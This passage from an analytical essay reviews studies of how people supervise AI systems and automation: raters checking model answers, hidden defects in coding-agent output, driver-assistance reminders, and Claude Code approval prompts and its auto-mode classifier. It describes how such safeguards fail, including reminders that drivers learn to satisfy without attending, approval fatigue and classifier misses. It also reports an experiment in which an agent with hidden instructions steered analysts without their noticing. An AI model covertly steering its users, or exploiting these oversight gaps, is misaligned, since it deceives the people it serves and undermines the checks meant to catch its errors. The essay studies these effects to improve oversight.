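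Prescribing alerts can miss a larger share of mistakes and still help, because the students missed so many on their own. By the formula above, alerts reduce missed mistakes if they cover more than about 41% of all mistakes. A more reliable system might make students even less vigilant, but if they caught nothing that the alerts missed, the threshold would rise only to 56%. These thresholds don't account for false alarms. Students left out a safe drug 64% of the time when the software wrongly warned about it, and about 7% of the time when they had no alerts.

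The robot also helped a great deal. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so students who kept its marks and found an average of 3.3 of the other five would end up with 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for students working alone. A factory manager would be right to prefer using the robot, unless the defects it missed were much more dangerous than the rest.

The British trial of computer-aided breast cancer detection from which Alberdi and colleagues drew their readers found no significant effect on accuracy. A later analysis of the same data, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. According to Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, a study of more than 429,000 American mammograms found that after clinics introduced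 the software, readers recalled more healthy women and biopsies rose by 20%. This harm came mainly from false alarms rather than from readers being reassured when the software flagged nothing.

Modern AI has done much better. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a 29% increase, and did 44% fewer readings with AI support. False alarms were only slightly more common.

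Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so finding more of them doesn't prove that the AI made screening safer. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better test, because they include those that a radiologist wrongly dismissed. The AI group had 82 and the standard group had 93. Chance could explain that difference, and the true effect could range from about 35% fewer to 18% more. This makes a large loss of safety unlikely, even though the trial removed the second reader from most mammograms and gave the remaining one a reason to be less careful.

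The radiologists may still have looked less carefully at mammograms with low scores. MASAI measured the combined effect of the AI's detections, the change in staffing and any change in vigilance, just as crash records for automatic braking reflect both the brakes and the driver's response. To isolate the change in vigilance, researchers would have to give radiologists mammograms of cancers that the AI had scored low, and show the scores to some radiologists but not others. Alberdi and colleagues tried to do this with the older software.

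## Experiments with people checking AI output

The aids in those experiments either flagged a problem or didn't. A language model usually produces a complete answer, often with reasons, so the person checking it has to find any errors in finished work. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people are bad at this and often feel confident in work that contains an error.

### An average that hides two effects

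In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The 3,957 questions resembled those that people overseeing AI have to answer, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. At least three people judged each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

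In one condition the raters worked alone. In another they saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but no indication of the model's confidence. In the last, Google's model Gemini split each question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | On questions the model got wrong | On questions the model got right |
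|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Question split up by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. On its own, Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong. Accuracy on those questions fell by 16.1 points, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. Accuracy on the other 65.3% rose by 7.3 points, which raised it by 4.8. A company that tracked only the average might conclude that the help was harmless, although its raters were correcting 44% fewer of the model's errors.

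Whether this matters depends on what the raters are for. If a company simply uses their answers, and all errors are equally bad, the average is the right measure. If the raters are there to catch the model's mistakes, the loss matters most, because the gain on the other questions only means fewer false alarms. For example, in one set of agent tasks, raters working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. With help they missed 18.8% or 15.1%, though they became better at recognising safe plans. People reading mammograms with the help of software showed a similar trade-off.

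Sonnet and the unaided raters were both wrong on 22% of questions. If their errors had been independent, as Radpour hopes errors by people and AI largely are, that figure would have been 13%. The difference is probably due in part to some questions being hard for everyone. When raters were given Sonnet's candidate answers, they and Sonnet were both wrong on almost 28%.

Carelessness may not be the main reason. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% of the time on a set about emotional conversations. Picking at random would have worked better. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers that Sonnet preferred may have seemed plausible to them too, or the rationales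 may have persuaded them.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so part of the fall may be due to differences between the conditions other than the help. "Wrong" refers to each model's answer in a separate test, not to the advice a rater saw. On some factual questions, the tested model could search the web but the assistant couldn't. This mismatch probably reduces the measured difference between the two kinds of question more than it inflates it.

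One way to preserve the raters' corrections is to collect their judgements before they see any AI output, and then choose between the rater's answer and the AI's. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would give 78.0% accuracy. But the selection rules Shi and colleagues tried were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone, because confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right.

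### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed the checking stage by stage to find where it failed, which a fall in the number of errors caught doesn't show. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that an automated test exposed, and in two it wrote code that passed the test but contained a hidden defect. Participants couldn't hand in their work until it passed the test.

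The test is a safety layer with narrow coverage, and the researchers told everyone that it checked only basic functionality. One hidden defect made the code ignore refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers could trace 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect:

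| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the passing test alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Investigated a specific risk, but not the right one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants missed or failed to fix 61% of the defects, but seldom because they hadn't checked at all. The largest group had rerun an example or asked the agent to check its own work. Telling these people to check would have achieved little, since they thought they already were. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts.

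Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. They were no more likely to check than before, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work don't usually get that hint, so 28% may be the more realistic figure.

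Seeing the test fail may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is shaky because the 11 attempts came from six people and some defects were far harder to find than others. Participants who hadn't yet seen a failure in that half of the session fixed 39%, so the failure may not have helped at all. Still, the result doesn't support the worry that people who have just seen a safeguard catch something will relax on the next task.

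Every task included the automated test, so the experiment can't show whether the test made anyone less careful. One participant said of the available checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", despite the warning about what the test covered. Without a test, that person might have examined the code more closely, or might have missed the obvious errors too.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar gap between completing a task and doing it correctly. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science assessment that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less and spent the time breaking the task down and examining the agent's work. Participants chose how much to delegate, so those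 who would have struggled anyway may have delegated the most.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an AI system is right can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model they used almost always answered these questions wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

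In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
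|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth: the same, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. The advice also made people much more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

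Payment helped somewhat. In the fourth experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and answered more questions correctly. Some of the lost care therefore returned when mistakes had consequences, which is consistent with people being careless partly because mistakes cost them nothing. But most of the effect remained. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Larger stakes might reduce the effect further.

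Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong, seems too strong. Whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person can know about it, and most people have had many correct answers from AI. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The experiments show what happens when a system that people have reason to trust goes beyond its competence without any visible sign. They don't show that people would decline so rarely if they had already seen the advice fail, or that AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use.

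### Judgement calls without a right answer

Unlike the film questions, many decisions that companies leave to experts have no right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal analysis worked with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the specialists had about an hour to estimate how an advisory service had affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend expanding the service or ending it.

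The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, the agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for one option, picked by coin flip. The agent also had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had no effect. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

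KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The delay would matter for a borderline result, such as the one for the final recommendation, but it can hardly explain the 86% figure.

The analysts may not have done anything wrong, since both options were defensible and someone who hears a good argument for one may reasonably choose it. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't say how many were persuaded and how many just followed the agent. The agent also seems to have made the work much better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

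The result is more worrying if the expert is supposed to be a second, independent check. Ten analysts who use the same agent may reach the same conclusion because the agent leans that way, and a manager who treats their conclusions as independent will overrate the evidence. Sagan warned about this kind of common-mode failure in nuclear security. Asking the experts won't reveal the problem, since most of them didn't mention the agent.

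### What people say about checking

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check its output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do.

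The experiments suggest that these figures overstate how much checking protects people. Almost everyone in the coding experiment checked, and most of them still missed the defect or failed to fix it. About one in nine people who answered the open question said they check when something looks suspicious, which misses errors that look correct.

Their reasons for not checking resemble those researchers have proposed for why people don't check other kinds of automation. Some had checked at first but stopped once the AI proved reliable, which is how automation complacency develops. Others used AI only for unimportant things, or thought checking defeated the purpose. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Nobody in the published examples mentioned a filter or other safeguard as a reason to relax, but Kelley and colleagues didn't ask about safeguards.

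When Kelley and colleagues asked people which notices they liked, respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred direct advice, such as to double-check for accuracy. They also liked statements about rigorous testing and about protecting privacy and security, and the researchers recommend that companies describe the processes that make their products safe. The survey didn't measure whether any notice changed people's behavior. If people compensate for protections they notice, as Hedlund thought, a popular message about rigorous testing could lead them to check AI output less.

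### What the absence of a label implies

A notice can also change how people treat unlabeled items. Warnings on some false headlines may make readers more inclined to believe headlines without a warning, including false ones. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect.

Researchers have found similar effects with labels on AI-generated images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some of the content was labelled, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports the same result from a German experiment with Instagram-style posts, but the effect on unlabelled images was only about a fifth as large as the effect on labelled ones.

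With an effect of that size, partial labelling can still do more good than harm. Suppose a site labels half of its AI-generated images. Each unlabelled AI image gains a fifth as much credibility as each labelled one loses, so the offset share is 20%. If the site labels only a sixth of them, there are five unlabelled AI images for each labelled one, and their gains cancel the benefit. This assumes that the effect on each unlabelled image stays the same however many labels people see. That is probably wrong, because people who see hardly any labels have little reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

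Readers can reasonably trust unlabelled items somewhat more when others are labelled. If half of all images are AI-generated and a site labels half of those, only a third of the unlabelled images are AI-generated. But readers who overestimate how much the site labels will trust the unlabelled images too much. If they believe it labels 90% of AI images, they will think that only 9% of the unlabelled ones are AI-generated. Similarly, a developer who sees an action classifier block a few commands learns something true about the rest, but can easily conclude too much if nobody says which commands the classifier never examines.

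Labels also have direct effects that their designers may not want. In the two experiments on news posts, a label on the image made people less willing to believe and share the post even when its claim was true. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts with and without a notice that AI had written them. The notice made correct posts less credible and misinformation more credible. In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026) found that such a label didn't make messages less persuasive. A company therefore can't assume that users who read a disclaimer will be more careful.

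These labels show people where content came from. People might respond much more strongly to a notice that a second model has already checked an agent's commands for problems, because it gives them a reason to think their own check is unnecessary. Kelley and colleagues mention earlier trials of warnings and checking tools that often helped people detect errors, but a tool that points out possible errors is also different from a notice of protection.

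### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these experiments varied whether people believed a safety layer was present. Shi and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without AI help. Herdagdelen and colleagues varied what the agent recommended, Dissanayake and colleagues varied the defects, and the label researchers varied what people knew about the source. The results are good evidence that people rely too much on AI output in some conditions, but only indirect evidence about risk compensation, since someone can accept a wrong answer because it is convincing, without thinking about safeguards.

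To test directly whether a safety layer makes people less careful, researchers could give everyone the same agent with the same defects and tell a random half that a second model checks the agent's work. If that half missed more defects, their belief in the checker would be the cause, because nothing else would differ between the groups. Randomly turning the checker itself on and off would also show whether it catches more defects than people miss by being less careful. Researchers could also tell some people that the checker catches 60% of errors and others that it catches 99%, which would help show whether people adjust their care to the protection they expect or check less out of habit.

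Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 39% of the hidden defects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 39% to 29%, researchers would need about 350 attempts in each group, and more if each person made several attempts. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 attempts in total.

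## How people supervise driver assistance and coding agents in use

Field studies can show how people behave after a system has worked well for weeks, which experiments lasting an hour or two can't. However, they rarely control who uses the system or when. Some of the most detailed field studies concern partial driving automation, which steers the car, holds a set speed and slows down for traffic. The driver has to keep watching the road and take over when the system fails.

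Partial automation drives the car, and the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes, much as a developer at an approval prompt is supposed to catch a coding agent's. The automation is therefore not itself a safety layer. The feature most like an external safety layer is the reminder to inattentive drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, worked with MIT to lend volunteers around Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks and film them driving it. The car had a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take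 both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected these figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to 29 drivers, including the original ten. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. Group A used the original version, group B a version that kept the steering engaged more continuously, and group C a version with more urgent warnings to hold the wheel. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

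| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B started out no more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and perhaps less. Their distraction with Pilot Assist then roughly tripled, as one would expect if they became complacent as the system kept working. But group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, and group A's from about an hour. Hands-off driving was also still rare despite the large multiples, since group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four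 minutes in total among ten people.

Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the car or the cameras rather than to the automation.

Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, although they were only slightly more distracted than the other groups when driving manually. In training, the researchers had told groups A and B about the system's limits but emphasised its benefits to group C. If that difference in training caused the higher distraction, drivers were responding to their beliefs about the system as well as their experience with it.

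However, the researchers had also recruited people who drove more on motorways. Group C's drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while the other groups averaged less than 20 minutes in the whole month. Group C's drivers could easily have become complacent within days. The study can't separate these explanations from each other or from the new software.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

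IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second study, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder, then issued increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

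The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned to nudge the wheel and carry on, so the fall in escalations alone would wrongly suggest that they had become more attentive.

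About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which may have encouraged drivers to treat them as a nuisance. The strongest penalty, a lockout, didn't work on everyone either, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether reminders made anyone less careful. It does show that a safeguard can lose much of its value when it relies on a sign of attention that people can give without paying attention. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because a click doesn't show that the user has read the command.

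Warnings don't reliably correct drivers' beliefs about driver assistance systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla. A driver who thinks the car drives itself may pay less attention to the road without deciding to take a risk.

### Speed and crashes

Drivers may also use the technology to go faster. IIHS researchers reported in 2021 that people were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit on motorways when using adaptive cruise control, with or without lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, and drivers may set that speed above the limit and leave it there. But Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which drivers using adaptive cruise control left longer gaps and braked more gently, so its overall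 effect on safety could be positive or negative.

Crash records don't show a clear benefit from partial automation. In 2024, IIHS reported that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front than Rogues without crash avoidance systems. Most of that reduction probably came from other equipment. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* gives a 49% reduction for Rogues with only collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and 54% for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Going from 54% to 62% would still cut the remaining crashes by 17%.

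But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on slow roads as on fast ones, even though drivers have little reason to use it on slow roads. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. IIHS therefore suspects that some other difference in the cars or their drivers, such as better headlights, explains the result. Automotive Dive reports that BMWs with partial automation had no fewer crashes than those with only lane departure prevention. An IIHS vice-president quoted in 32cars.ru's *IIHS verdict* says the institute's data still "doesn't show a benefit from that type of technology".

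This could mean that drivers' inattention cancels the safety that automation adds, or that automation adds little because emergency braking and lane departure prevention already stop many of the same crashes. These comparisons also don't show that partial automation makes crashes more common, even though drivers in the field studies were more distracted when using it. A lapse of attention may matter less while the car is steering and braking.

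### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Coding agents produce better records of supervision than cars do, because the company running the agent can count every approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

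Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, not a decline in care. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupt at nearly twice the rate of new users, but they still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

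Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to give missing technical context or corrections, and 17% when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the reasons are similar at all levels of experience, experienced users interrupt to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

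Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action can't be undone. A developer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file, but stopping it after it has sent an email doesn't bring the email back. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents using its public API are irreversible. Experienced users may therefore have replaced approval with another kind of care for most errors, but given up care over the few actions that could do lasting harm.

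Selection may explain part of the pattern. The records cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct. To tell good supervision from neglect, we would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes people miss.

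### What a 97% approval rate shows

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are approving commands by reflex. Anthropic treated the 97% approval rate as a sign that many were doing so when it announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default. But if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of commands. OpenAI's reviewing model, which doesn't get tired, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

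Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they read some of what it shows them. A plan appears once and can determine the next hour's work, so reading it is worth the time. The rejection rate is an imperfect measure of supervision, though, because people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that approval prompts weren't providing much protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

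OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to a mode in which the computer enforces no limits, and that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with the word "python". An automated reviewer adds protection for people who had already stopped checking.

### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

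Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
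|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have caught 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which is where a second check was needed. The commands that the classifier allowed may have been less obviously dangerous, and so harder for people to catch too.

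The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain why people missed about 83% of the commands early in the session. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have had too little at stake because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

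The classifier's 89% may also be too favourable. A dangerous command that replaces an unrelated one has no connection to the user's request, so it is easier to recognise. Agents' real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic found that when its classifier missed a real case, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

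The experiment's main limitation is that it doesn't test risk compensation. Anthropic didn't tell any group of testers that a classifier was in place, so the results can't show whether people check less when they know about one. They do show that people can be a very weak safeguard when they are the only one.

These results also don't apply to unusually careful developers, for whom Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression". Anthropic introduced the mode for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. About five months later, it made auto mode the default on several plans for anyone who hadn't chosen another mode, whether or not they had been reviewing carefully. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

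### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level of severity tested.

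These figures don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions are longer. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the comparison. The true flagging rates could just as well make auto mode look even better.

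Users also chose their own mode, and some go back to manual approval when the stakes are high. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if people supervise them better. Simple comparisons of seat-belt use between American states had the same selection problem. To avoid it, Anthropic could randomly assign new users a default mode and count serious harm in all their sessions.

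### What people do when the prompts stop

Auto mode seems to change how people work. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. An employee of Gusto says that seeing auto mode block at the right time "gives us the confidence to move quickly". This fairly directly describes taking more risk in response to a protection, though doing so may be entirely reasonable.

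The same people still do some checks themselves. The Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their caution may not be typical. But they show that people can relax about routine work and still be careful with other tasks.

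Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than others. Adopters may have been more productive anyway, but suppose that auto mode caused the whole increase and that dangerous commands rose by 25% too. The offset would depend heavily on how careful the developer had been:

| Share of dangerous commands the developer used to catch | Reduction in harm if use stays the same | Reduction if use rises 25% | Offset share | Use would have to rise this much to cancel the benefit |
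|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, like the testers | 87% | 84% | 4% | 7.8 times |
| 50% | 78% | 72% | 7% | 4.5 times |
| 80% | 45% | 31% | 31% | 1.8 times |

This assumes that the classifier always catches 89% and that the extra commands are no more harmful than the others. The second assumption may be wrong for overnight work, because nobody is there to notice a problem while it is still small. A count of code changes also leaves out shifts in the kind of work people give agents.

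The clearest sign of compensation is self-reported. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, of whom 55% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and 82% when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention in such an environment because they relied on the sandbox.

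Granting more permissions inside a good sandbox is sensible, so these answers don't show that anyone granted too many. Other answers suggest causes besides the sandbox. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee described hardly reviewing anything when a deadline was three hours away.

Other companies have published less about their users. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review than with manual approval. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar classifier in the coding tool Cursor. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Neither company reports how often people catch harmful actions or compares harm before and after the change. Their figures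 show that people now see far fewer prompts, but don't measure how carefully people treat the remaining ones.

### Sharing the job with a model

An experiment with people outside the software industry comes closer to testing this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

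One group of participants decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
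|---|---|---|---|
| Participant decides everything | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| Model handles some actions | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

People who shared the job with a model approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, as expected under risk compensation, but the difference of about six points could be due to chance. They also saw fewer prompts, which should have left them less tired and more careful, and this could have hidden some compensation.

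The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. They didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups, which gives little support to the idea that writing rules made them feel protected. Yan can't say why they approved more. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

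The result for the group helped by a model is still worrying, because people in it were no more likely to refuse when prompted, even though a prompt was much stronger evidence of a problem. Seven of the group's ten prompts concerned an unrequested action, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided everything. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The developer, who may not have read a command for hours, then has to judge an agent that has just attempted several actions the classifier flagged as dangerous.

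## How organisations choose, test and release AI systems behind safeguards

Organisations make larger decisions about AI systems before developers are asked to approve individual commands. A company that trains models chooses which ones to release, and a firm that buys a model chooses how long to test it and how many people will check its work. Companies that train models state in their policies that safeguards affect their release decisions.

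### Release on condition of safeguards

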